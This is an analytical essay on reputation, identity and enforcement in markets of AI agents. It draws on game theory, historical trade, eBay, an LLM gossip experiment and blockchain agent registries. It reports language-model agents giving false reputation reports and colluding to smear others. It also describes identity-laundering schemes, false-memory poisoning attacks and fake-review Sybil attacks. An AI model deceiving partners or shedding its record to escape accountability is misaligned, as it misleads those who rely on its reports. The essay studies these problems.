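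### Partners who never meet again

Agents on an open market may deal with a different stranger each time. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Michihiro Kandori showed that a community can still sustain cooperation, even if each member knows only what has happened to it. Once an agent is cheated, it starts to cheat everyone it meets, its victims do the same, and the cheating eventually reaches the agent that started it. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), Ellison found that this contagion can sustain cooperation even if players cannot recognise each other and are not extremely patient, and that the cooperation survives small amounts of noise.

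Contagious punishment still mostly hurts agents that have done nothing wrong. It also works only if everyone is willing to cooperate in the first place. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) showed that a small share of players with fixed habits destabilises the earlier mechanisms. One agent that always cheats, perhaps because of a bug, could set off the contagion by itself. Heller and Mohlin found a different combination of strategies that sustains cooperation when each player can see a few of its partner's past actions.

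Kandori's other main result looks more useful for AI agents. If every member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates the labels by a fixed rule, it can reach any outcome that benefits everyone. The community then punishes only the cheater, as long as the cheater can't replace its label with a new one.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked how many people need to know about such a label. In their model, a donor can give a stranger a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself. Helping raises the donor's "image score" by one and refusing lowers it by one. Biologists call this pattern indirect reciprocity because the return for helping comes from a third party. In a simulation with 100 players and a cost of one tenth of the benefit, after 166 generations natural selection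 had left only players who helped anyone with a score of zero or more. With random mutations added, cooperation came and went in cycles. Players who helped everybody gradually spread, and then cheats spread by exploiting them.

Nowak and Sigmund's condition for cooperation is *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance that a player knows its partner's score, *c* is what a donor gives up by helping, and *b* is what the recipient gains. If donors help anyone they don't know to be a cheat, a cheat receives (1 − *q*)*b* on average and gives up nothing, while an honest player receives *b* and gives up *c*. The honest player does better if *qb* > *c*, which is the same condition.

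Here *q* is the probability that each later partner, separately, knows about the breach. Earlier it was the probability that the breach came out at all, in which case everyone knew and B could never cheat again. B now earns 1 from a round with a partner who knows and 3 from a round with one who doesn't, because B's record is already spoiled and it may as well keep cheating. When we include the first breach, which no partner could have known about in advance, the condition for honesty in the standard example becomes *q* ≥ 1/(2δ).

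| Discount factor δ | Needed *q* if a breach comes out to everyone or no one | Needed *q* if each later partner may or may not know |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

As δ approaches 1, the figure in the last column falls towards one half and the figure in the other column falls towards zero. One half is Nowak and Sigmund's *c*/*b* for this example, since keeping a promise costs B 1 and being trusted is worth 2 to a cheat. At δ = 0.8, a shared register that caught only one breach in three would keep B honest if everyone consulted it, but word of mouth that caught every breach would not if it reached only half of B's later partners.

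### When refusing is the right thing to do

Image scoring lowers the score of anyone who refuses to help, even if they refuse a known cheat. If A turned B away after the $700 bill, A's score would fall and others might avoid A. To protect its score, A would have to keep dealing with cheats, who would then go unpunished. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reports that later theorists found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when players occasionally make mistakes.

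The remedy is to take the partner's standing into account when judging an action. An agent then loses its good standing if it refuses to help a partner in good standing, but not if it refuses one in bad standing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically through the possible rules and found eight that keep cooperation stable despite errors, known as the "leading eight". *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) lists what the eight have in common. Good players help each other and stay good by doing so, a player who refuses to help a good one becomes bad, a good player can refuse to help a bad one and stay good, and a bad player can recover by helping a good one. The rules differ in how they judge players who help a bad partner.

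| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a partner in good standing | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a partner in good standing | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a partner in bad standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a partner in bad standing | Bad | Good | Good |

Glynatsi and colleagues also calculate how much good standing is worth. When the rules ignore the donor's earlier standing and players help only those in good standing, it is worth exactly one extra benefit *b*, because a player who loses it can regain it the next time it helps someone. Rules that make good standing harder to regain raise its value, so reputation can outweigh larger temptations, but they also do more harm to an agent that lost its good standing by mistake.

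Standing requires more information than image scoring. To judge whether A was right to refuse B, an observer has to know B's standing at the time, which depends on the standing of everyone B had refused, and so on. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, object that image scoring gives unreliable incentives and that standing breaks down when information is patchy. They propose records that depend only on an agent's own past behaviour. A marketplace that logs every transaction could easily compute standing, but agents that pick up scattered reports from each other probably could not.

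### Merchants, fairs and eBay

The best-known historical community that seems to have worked this way is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sold their goods through overseas agents, who could easily have stolen from them. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economic historian Avner Greif, who studied the traders' letters, argues that they hired agents only from within their own group and that all of them shunned an agent who had cheated any one of them. Around 1055, word spread that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him until he paid compensation.

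Greif's account also includes something like standing, since a trader who cheated a known cheat suffered no penalty. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie re-examined the letters in 2012 and argued that the traders also used courts and dealt with outsiders, and that the evidence for collective shunning rests on very few cases. Greif disputes their reading. The letters show that news of an agent's misconduct spread and harmed him, but it is less clear that reputation alone kept agents honest.

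Shunning gets harder as a market grows and traders no longer know each other. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models one solution, using the medieval Champagne fairs as its example. Before a deal, a merchant can pay a private judge, the "law merchant", to find out whether the other side has any unpaid judgments. Only merchants who have checked can bring a complaint if they are then cheated, so each has a reason to pay for the checks that keep the others honest. The judge can award damages but has no power to collect them. A cheat pays anyway, because an unpaid judgment would put off every later partner who checked. The judge thus lets every merchant find out about breaches that only some would otherwise know of, which moves merchants from the last column of the earlier table to the middle one.

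*The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), by Paul Resnick, Richard Zeckhauser and colleagues, reports a field experiment that measured how much an established reputation adds to the price buyers will pay. An established seller of vintage postcards sold matched lots under his usual name and under new names he had created. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots sold under his usual name. In a smaller experiment with new names, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay.

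The premium shows that buyers use the record, but it is small compared with what a dishonest seller could take. A seller who keeps a buyer's payment and sends nothing can gain close to the full price of the item. If he then has to start again under a new name, he loses about 8% of the price on each later sale, so the premium alone makes honesty worthwhile only if he expects more than twelve similar sales. Most eBay sellers are more honest than the premium alone would lead us to expect, perhaps because many are honest anyway and because eBay and the payment companies can penalise fraud.

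### Gossip among language-model agents

The clearest test of indirect reciprocity in AI agents so far is the gossip experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which nine agents running on the same language model played a donation game. One agent could pay 1 to give another 5, and no two agents met twice. In the gossip version, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The prompt described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, with a discount factor of 0.99.

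In theory, gossip should be able to support cooperation here. A donor gives up *c* now and can expect to receive *b* in its next turn as a recipient, so helping is worthwhile if the discount factor is at least *c*/*b*, or 0.2 in this game. Everyone refusing to help is also an equilibrium, which is consistent with the folk theorem. Without gossip, later partners can't know what a donor did, so refusing is the only equilibrium. Gossip also can't support cooperation if the agents know which round is the last.

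The table shows the share of decisions in which donors helped, averaged over five runs. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four models as reasoning models and the rest as chat models.

| Model | No gossip, no stated end | Gossip, no stated end | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (thinking) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
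| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (not thinking) | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |

The reasoning models' behavior closely matches the theory. They help when a good reputation can benefit them later and almost never otherwise. All the games lasted 36 rounds, but the researchers told some agents that the game would go on indefinitely and others that it would end after round 36. That difference alone reduced how often DeepSeek helped from 100% to 0%. An operator who wants its agents to keep promises for the sake of their reputation should therefore be careful about telling them when a contract ends. GPT-4o mini mostly helped whatever the prompt said about the ending, which is good for its partners but also makes it easy to exploit.

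The averages don't show how much cooperation could vary between runs. Qwen3's 69% has a standard error of 24 points, about as large as it would be if each run ended in nearly full cooperation or nearly none. One would expect this in a game with a good equilibrium and a bad one. Results also varied with the game. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with five agents, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time with gossip, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 23%.

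Gossip remained fairly effective despite abuse. Agents gave less and less help to an agent that always refused to help, as reports about it accumulated. Other tests added pairs of agents that never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluding pair. Some agents made false reports without being set up to do so. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3 condemned one for refusing when it had helped. Cooperation fell sharply when the messages were replaced with only a 0 or 1 and the agents hadn't agreed which number was good. Even when they had agreed, several models did worse than with written messages.

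These results warrant caution. With nine agents and 36 rounds, each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so the agents had little record of one another to judge by. The prompts for the gossip version also told donors that everyone could read the message about them and that it might affect how others treated them. The models could use reputation once the prompt had pointed it out, but they might overlook it in a messier setting. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better or find new ways to cheat.

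The theory behind the experiment also has weaknesses. In Zhu and colleagues' proof, agents report truthfully because their earnings don't depend on what they report. But this gives them no reason to prefer truth to lies, so a small payment for a good review could be enough to make them lie. The proof also uses reports of the action alone, so an agent that refused to help a known cheat would be reported as a refuser and lose later help. Image scoring has the same flaw. Written messages can avoid it by including the reason for the refusal, which may partly explain why they worked better than a 0 or a 1.

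Agents that learn by trial and error, without reasoning in words, may find reputation much harder to discover. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) tested a single learning agent in a population that already followed simple standing or stern judging. The learner's reward for helping comes late and indirectly, because one agent judges the action and other agents respond to the judgment. Four existing learning methods each produced an agent that acted the same way whatever its partner's reputation. In the paper's own method, the learner builds a model of how the others judge and respond, then traces the effect of each action through that model. This method earned 99% of the reward that full cooperation would bring. However, the learner only had to fit into a population with working norms. A market of agents that are all learning at once would first have to reach such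 norms, and it could settle on universal distrust instead.

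## Whether AI agents have the stable identity that reputation needs

Reputation attaches a record to a player, which is useful only if the same player returns in the next round. An AI agent's operator can replace its language model, rewrite its instructions, wipe its memory, or shut it down and start a copy under another name. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) concludes that reputation cannot govern such agents at all.

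### The argument

The argument's first premise is that reputation depends on eight conditions. Others must be able to observe behaviour, remember it, and learn from seeing someone else punished. The rated party must have a lasting identity, meet others repeatedly, behave roughly as it did before, mind being punished, and have no easy way to get a new identity. According to the argument, people meet these conditions because each has one body that persists, suffers and can't be copied.

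The second premise is that language-model agents have nothing comparable. An agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools and memory, and its operator can replace each part separately. Its character depends partly on its instructions. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which assigning a persona made a model's output up to six times as toxic. Its memory is stored outside the model, where others can edit it, and one attack planted false memories with a 98.2% success rate. Anyone with the agent's files can also run a thousand copies of it.

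The paper argues that a score therefore attaches to an agent's label, such as a registered name or a wallet address, and not to the working parts that act. It calls the label the container and the working parts the configuration. Suppose B has kept its promise 200 times, and its operator then installs a cheaper model that ignores spending limits. B's name and ratings stay the same. The paper calls this "config-swap laundering". In "clean-slate laundering", the operator drops a name with bad ratings and restarts the same software under a new one. In "fork laundering", someone copies a trusted agent, alters the copy and exploits its resemblance to the original.

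The paper's title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct personality states. Courts have never settled which of these states should answer for a crime or a contract. The comparison seems less useful for trade than for criminal law, since A needs to predict what B will do and needs B to have some reason to behave, but doesn't need to know whether B is guilty.

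Replacing an agent's parts weakens reputation as a forecast of its behavior much more than as a reason to behave well. If B's operator deliberately installs a model that cheats, it risks the same later business as if it had instructed the old model to cheat. But if a model provider's update makes B careless, the threat of lost business couldn't have prevented that, because nobody chose to make B careless. The threat still gives B's operator a reason to test updates before using them.

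Hu and colleagues accept that reputation worked in RepuNet, a simulated society of agents whose identities and configurations stayed fixed. Their argument is therefore about open markets where those conditions fail, and their description of reputation as "structurally inapplicable" seems too strong.

### Firms replace their parts too

Firms also change their staff, owners and methods while keeping their names. The economist David Kreps argued in an essay on corporate culture that a firm's name can carry a reputation from one short-lived owner to the next, because each owner wants to sell the name in good condition. A recognisable culture helps because customers then know how the firm will act, whoever works there.

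The prospect of selling a name gives even an owner who will soon leave a reason not to cheat. In the standard example, suppose each owner of B stays for one round and then sells the name. An owner with a clean name earns 2 in that round instead of 1. At δ = 0.8 the name is worth 5, because a buyer gets the extra 1 now and can resell the name a round later for 5, which is worth 4 today. An owner who cheats gains 1 but loses the resale worth 4, as much as an owner who stayed forever would lose.

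This works only if the next buyer hears of the breach before paying. Customers may also not notice that a name has been sold. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) summarises two of Steven Tadelis's models of markets in names. In one, skilled owners can sell their names to less skilled ones, so a good name is weaker evidence about its holder, but still some evidence. In the other, owners stay honest until they leave because they can then sell their names privately. Neither result protects A against a buyer who wants to ruin the name. Someone who could gain 10 by cheating on one large order would pay 5 for a trusted name first.

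Hu and colleagues reply that corporate reputation rests on human beings, since shareholders lose wealth and executives can go to prison. This is fair, but most agents today also have a firm behind them. A better reply is that an agent can change faster and less visibly than a firm. A firm's employees usually leave a few at a time, whereas B's operator can replace everything that produces B's behaviour between two messages without A seeing the change. A can therefore predict behaviour less reliably from B's name than from a firm's name, even if the owner's incentive is the same.

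### The operator and the version

Hu and colleagues also argue that punishment can't lastingly change a model whose weights are frozen after training. In the "virtual jail" they imagine, an agent whose context says it has been punished may write contritely, but the effect disappears when the context is cleared.

But deterrence can work on an agent that learns nothing from past punishment, as long as the expected loss affects its current choice. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, reasoning models with frozen weights responded to such a loss once the prompt described it. B's operator can supply such a prompt, and has reason to because the operator loses the money. It can also retrain, restrict or replace B after bad reviews. Hu and colleagues treat replacement as a loss of identity, but here it would be the correction that reputation is supposed to produce.

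This reply fails when the loss doesn't fall on anyone who can act on it. Hu and colleagues describe three levels. At the first, an identifiable operator bears the consequences. At the second, there is a long chain of delegation, and some person takes the blame for conduct they barely controlled. At the third, there is no operator, as when one agent launches another or somebody abandons an agent that is still running. They expect the web to move towards the second and third levels, and point to blockchain agents that control their own wallets, but give no figure for how much business such agents do. A can also decline to deal with an agent when no operator is responsible for it.

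*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) distinguishes a protocol identity, which is an entry in a register, from an economic identity, which is a party that pays when something goes wrong. B can have a permanent, cryptographically secure entry while its operator stays unknown, leaving A with very little to threaten.

A third reply, which Hu and colleagues themselves favour, is to tie the score to a tested version of the agent. Under "configuration binding", cryptographic proofs would show which model, prompt, tools and memory were running, and any change would trigger a new evaluation and reset the reputation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes combining fingerprints of the agent's code and behaviour, so that others could notice a swapped model even if the authority that certified the agent had been compromised.

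The difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. If the proof covers only the model, B's operator can rewrite the prompt. If it covers memory too, B becomes a new agent after nearly every job and never builds up a record. Frequent resets also weaken the incentive. Suppose partners trust an agent with no record, and B's record survives to the next round with probability *s*. A breach then costs B

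δ*s* + (δ*s*)² + … = δ*s*/(1 − δ*s*)

To reach the gain of 1, δ*s* must be at least 1/2, so at δ = 0.8 *s* must be at least 0.625. If resets come more often than about once every 2.7 rounds on average, B does better by cheating. B's operator also chooses when to make changes, so it could overspend, alter one word of the prompt and start again with a clean record.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) suggests a compromise in which an agent keeps its identity through authorised updates and a version history records them. Agent A could then see that agent B has kept 200 promises, but only three since its last change of model. Even so, proof of what software an agent is running doesn't show how the agent will behave on a job it has never done, or after someone has fed it malicious instructions.

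Which record A should consult depends on why promises get broken. If B spent $700 because its model misreads currencies, other agents on that model probably share the fault, and the model version's record is the most informative. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index in which most agents ran on just three model families, so such a fault could be widespread. If B overspent because its operator wanted the fee, the operator's record matters more, and it should apply to every agent the operator runs. The agent's own record reflects its particular combination of prompt, tools and memory. One bad agent among a thousand good ones can go unnoticed in an operator's record, but that record is the only one of these whose loss necessarily costs somebody money.

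### What a fresh name costs

Losing its reputation can't hurt B more than starting again under a new name would. If new names are free and partners trust newcomers at once, B loses nothing by cheating and coming back as someone else. For reputation to deter cheating, newcomers must therefore be worse off than agents with good records.

Suppose partners refuse to deal with any name for its first *d* rounds. An agent that cheats and returns under a new name earns 1 instead of 2 in each of those rounds. If it has to wait one round, it loses 0.8 in present value, which is less than the 1 it gained by cheating. If it has to wait two, it loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, so two rounds are enough to make cheating unprofitable. The loss over *d* rounds is δ(1 − δ^*d*)/(1 − δ).

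| Rounds a newcomer must wait | Cost to a cheat who starts again | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 2.69 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 4.46 |

An honest newcomer loses more than a cheat because its wait starts immediately, while a cheat's starts a round later. The partners who turn the newcomer away also lose business. However long the wait, a cheat loses less than 4, so this method cannot deter cheating that gains 4 or more.

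Friedman and Resnick asked whether a community could avoid this waste. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but new names are free. Each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and is replaced by newcomers. The players can sustain complete cooperation without any dues if they all cooperate until anybody defects, and all defect from then on. A defector can't escape this by changing names. But a single accidental defection, or a single malicious player, ends cooperation for the whole community.

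Their alternative makes newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who is allowed to defect against it some of the time. They prove that in a large population with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the average payoff per round is at most 1 − α/(2 − α), where full cooperation would give 1. That is about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round and 0.89 if a fifth do. The loss is modest but grows with turnover, which might be high in an agent market with constant new arrivals. Dues also waste less than making newcomers wait, because established players benefit from them.

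Waiting periods have another weakness when the players are software. An operator can register a hundred names today, leave them idle, and use them as needed once the wait is over. Each name must therefore meet a requirement that an idle one can't, such as working at a discount. Small jobs may not be enough either. Hu and colleagues describe "speed washing", in which an agent completes thousands of trivial transactions within hours and then cheats on one valuable order.

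An entry fee is simpler than a bond because nobody has to judge whether a breach took place. In the standard example, a cheat would pay the fee one round later, so a fee of 1.25 costs 1 in today's terms and just cancels the gain from cheating. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. An agent that wanted only one deal, and would gain 1 from it, would not pay 1.25 to enter.

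"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies a single pseudonym for them in each market. A cryptographic method called a blind signature keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym it certified. People can still trade under other names, but nobody trusts those. For AI agents, the pseudonym would naturally belong to the operator, which could keep its identity private but couldn't shed its record. Someone would still have to check that one firm hadn't applied through ten subsidiaries.

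Gatta and colleagues add that a better reputation makes cheating more tempting, because it brings in more money to steal. In their model, an agent handles a volume of business *v*, earns a fee *f* on each unit if honest, and can take a share θ of the volume if it cheats. Leaving aside the cost of good service and any stake, cheating pays more in the current round when (θ − *f*)*v* exceeds the cost of starting again. If the agent can steal half of what it handles, its fee is 5%, and starting again costs $100, cheating pays more in that round once the agent handles more than about $222. The agent may still stay honest to keep later business, but a fixed cost of starting again protects its partners less as its volume grows.

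### Fake reviewers

When identities are easy to create, one party can also pose as many. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur studied networks that guard against faulty members by asking several of them to do the same job. This protection fails if one member secretly controls most of the identities. He showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions, such as all members having similar resources. For example, if a network required every identity to solve a computing puzzle, a party with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest member could maintain a hundred identities.

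In a reputation system, B's operator would use the extra identities to praise B. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no nontrivial symmetric rule for computing reputations can prevent this. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabeling the members doesn't change their scores, so the scores depend only on the pattern of who rated whom.

In the proof, B's operator creates a fake copy of the entire market, with one fake agent for each real one, and has the fake agents rate each other exactly as the real agents do. Because the two halves of the rating pattern are now identical, a rule that ignores names must give the best agent's copy, which B's operator owns, the same score as the best agent.

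Hu and colleagues cite this result for the claim that no Sybil-proof reputation function can exist for language-model agents, but the result covers only symmetric functions, which treat all raters alike. A can instead start with agents it already knows and count other agents' ratings only as far as a chain of trust connects those agents to A. If A trusts C with $300 and C trusts B with $200, A would risk at most $200 on B through that chain, however many fake agents vouch for B. *AgentValve (2026)* applies this idea to payments between agents.

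*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) reports that Cheng and Friedman showed some asymmetric rules to be Sybil-proof. It then proposes stricter requirements for resisting highly profitable attacks. But under these rules an honest stranger with no connection to A also gets no credit, so the newcomer's problem returns in another form.

### An open registry in practice

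ERC-8004, a public standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It has three registries. The first gives each agent an identity token, which its owner can sell and which links to a file describing the agent's services. The second stores feedback. The third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put it into use by the time of the main study.

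Almost anyone can leave feedback on an agent. A reviewer submits a number with optional tags and need not show that it ever dealt with the agent. Only the agent's registered owner and operators are barred from rating it, and they can get around this by opening another wallet. The standard warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, but leaves the filtering to whoever reads the feedback.

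*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
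| Median cost of faking a good score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first source of money. A shared source suggests but doesn't prove that one party controls the wallets, since a platform that pays its users' first transaction fees could leave the same trace. The reviewers' behaviour supports the suspicion. Some groups moved through long lists of agents giving the same scores with the same tags, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

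One perfect rating is enough to lift the median rated agent's score above 90 out of 100, and faking it costs one transaction fee. An agent with ten ratings averaging 70 would need 20 perfect ratings to reach 90, since (10 × 70 + 20 × 100)/30 = 90. Those 20 ratings would cost about five cents on Base. If readers take a plain average without limiting the scale, one out-of-range rating can do more damage. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

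The stakes were small too. The median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received $0.70 in total. That is 259 times the cost of a fake rating, but it may not be enough to make anyone build a reputation carefully.

*A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) describes the first 10,000 agents, which all registered within eight hours. Just 394 wallets owned them, and Liu could retrieve readable descriptions for only 72. One address had written 65.8% of the feedback.

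The registries have since grown. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 networks on 3 August 2026. Base had about a tenth of the identities and nearly four fifths of the feedback. Jin and colleagues did not look for Sybils, so we can't tell from their figures whether the feedback had become more honest. We also can't safely compare their figures with the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues found 11,705 feedback records on BNB Smart Chain, but the earlier study found 29,444 there in May, so the two studies must have counted differently.

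These measurements are good evidence that a score is close to worthless when names are nearly free and reviewers need no proof of purchase. They are much weaker evidence about reputation in general. On eBay, where reviews follow actual sales, buyers did pay extra for an established record. The registry data also provide almost no evidence that language-model agents lack a stable self, since fake reviews would have ruined the scores just as thoroughly if every agent had been human. The study did not establish that anybody lost money by relying on a false score. A fairer test would compare open feedback with feedback from paying customers, but only 669 of the 122,798 records on Base included a reference to a payment.

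## What enforcement is and who carries it out

If one transaction fee buys a near-perfect score, A needs something that works on a stranger whose record is uninformative. Enforcement can work here because it doesn't depend on later business. It can hold B to the $500 limit even if they meet only once, the round is known to be the last, or B's operator registered B's name that morning. But someone has to control B's money or options, and often someone also has to find out whether B kept its promise.

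### Prevention and penalty

A card that declines any charge past $500 prevents B from overspending. With a deposit, B can still overspend, but its operator then loses the deposit. Researchers who write norms for software agents make the same distinction. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) calls enforcement "regimented" if agents cannot violate a norm, and "regulated" if they can but face consequences such as a fine.

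*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) distinguishes regimentation from sanctions by the paths a system can take. Regimentation removes every path that contains a violation, while a sanction leaves those paths open and attaches a consequence to them. In the standard example, regimentation deletes the row in which A earns 0 and B earns 3. A then deals, because dealing earns it 2 and not dealing earns it 1. A sanction keeps the row but lowers B's payoff from 3.

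Prevention works whatever B's motives are. The card stops B whether it has misread a currency or wants the larger fee, and nobody has to investigate afterwards. However, *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that someone must be able to build the hard constraint, and that it allows no exceptions, even for a driver who has to break the speed limit in an emergency. If capacity costs $510 on the day and A's job is worth thousands, the card still declines. With a penalty, B could spend the $510 and defend the decision later. One of Yan and colleagues' sample rules includes such an exception, fining an agent for missing a deadline unless the agent is in an emergency.

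### How large a penalty must be

B gains 1 by breaking its promise in the standard example. Let β be the chance that somebody observes the breach, and *F* the penalty that follows. B then loses β*F* on average, so the promise holds if

β*F* ≥ 1, or *F* ≥ 1/β

Hobbes wanted the punishment to exceed the benefit of the breach. Dividing that benefit by β, the probability that a breach is noticed, adjusts his rule to account for breaches that nobody notices. The standard example sets β at 0.85, which gives a penalty of about 1.18 times the benefit.

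| Detection rate β | Penalty needed if B gains 1 | Penalty needed if B gains 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.18 | 11.8 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 | 4.00 | 40.0 |
| 0.05 | 20.00 | 200.0 |

These figures leave out lost business and assume that B pays at once. If the penalty arrives a round later, it has to be 1.47 at δ = 0.8. The last column shows the main advantage of penalties over reputation, which is that they can grow with the temptation, as long as B's operator can pay. Reputation could not deter a gain above 4 at that discount factor, however good the information was. The drawback of large penalties is that they sometimes fall on agents that tried to keep their word.

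Deterring B often takes a much smaller penalty than compensating A. Suppose B's operator earns a fee of 10% on whatever B buys. Overspending by $200 then earns the operator $20, and a penalty of $23.53 is enough to remove the temptation at β = 0.85. But if B overspends by mistake, A's firm loses $200 and the penalty covers only about an eighth of it. A's firm might therefore ask for a $200 penalty payable to itself. This would protect the firm better, but it would also give A a reason to report breaches that never happened.

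### Who holds the means

The promiser, the promisee or a third party can hold the means of enforcement. The table applies this to the $500 case.

| Who holds the means | Prevention | Penalty | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's operator | A limit in B's own purchasing code | Restricting or replacing B | The operator lifting the limit to earn a larger fee |
| A | A card that declines charges past $500 | Withholding B's fee | Late or faulty capacity, if the loss is larger than the fee |
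| A platform | Blocking the order | Suspending B's account | Deals made elsewhere |
| An escrow service | Holding A's money until delivery | Paying B's deposit to A | Faults that appear after it has released the money |
| A court | An order to stop | Damages | Breaches by operators it cannot identify or collect from |

Yan and colleagues sort enforcers differently, into a single authority, agents with the power to police others, and agents that enforce norms on themselves. B's operator has a reason to want self-enforcement even if it would profit from a breach, since B earns 2 instead of 1 if A can see that B is unable to cheat. But it is difficult to show A that the limit exists and that the operator can't quietly remove it.

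A is best placed to enforce B's commitment when it controls what B could misuse. For example, A can block its own card without a judge or B's cooperation. Withholding the fee is less satisfactory, because A can do so even when B has done everything right. Each side's power to punish then endangers the other, which is a common reason to bring in a third party.

B loses business when a platform suspends it, as it would with a bad reputation, but a suspension is a single decision that cuts B off from every customer on the platform, including those who never heard of the breach or would have dealt with B anyway. Courts can take much more from B's operator than a platform usually can, but a case takes months, and by then B may have made thousands of other purchases.

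### Deposits, contracts and mediators

In the standard example, B's operator posts a bond by depositing 1.18 with a third party that both sides accept. A then lets B buy. The third party compares the bill with the limit and either returns the deposit or takes it. Unlike the entry fee for new names, a bond costs an honest agent little, because the operator gets the money back. But it ties up money in the meantime, and an operator whose agent has a hundred such jobs open at once needs 118 on deposit. Somebody also has to judge each job.

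With escrow, A's firm instead pays $500 to an escrow service, which holds the money, pays the supplier once the capacity works, and returns whatever is left. The supplier knows the money exists, and A knows that nobody gets it before delivery. Escrow also limits B's spending to the amount in the account.

Two agents don't need a deposit if someone reliable enforces a contract that sets payments between them. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, for example, both could sign a contract under which an agent that defects alone pays its partner 1.5.

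| What an agent earns | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 2 | 1.5 (was 0) |
| It defects | 1.5 (was 3) | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. Any payment above 1 has this effect if every defection is detected. Both agents want to sign because each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it, and any payment stays between them.

A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied mediators that offer to play on behalf of whoever asks. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator announces that if both agents hand over their move, it will cooperate for both, and if only one does, it will defect for that one. If both hand over their move, each earns 2. An agent that then took its move back would face a defector and earn at most 1, so neither gains by leaving. The mediator can't force agents to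 take part or fine those who don't, but it must be able to make their moves for them. In the $500 case, it would have to place the order itself. Tewolde and colleagues included both contracts and mediators among the mechanisms they tested on language models.

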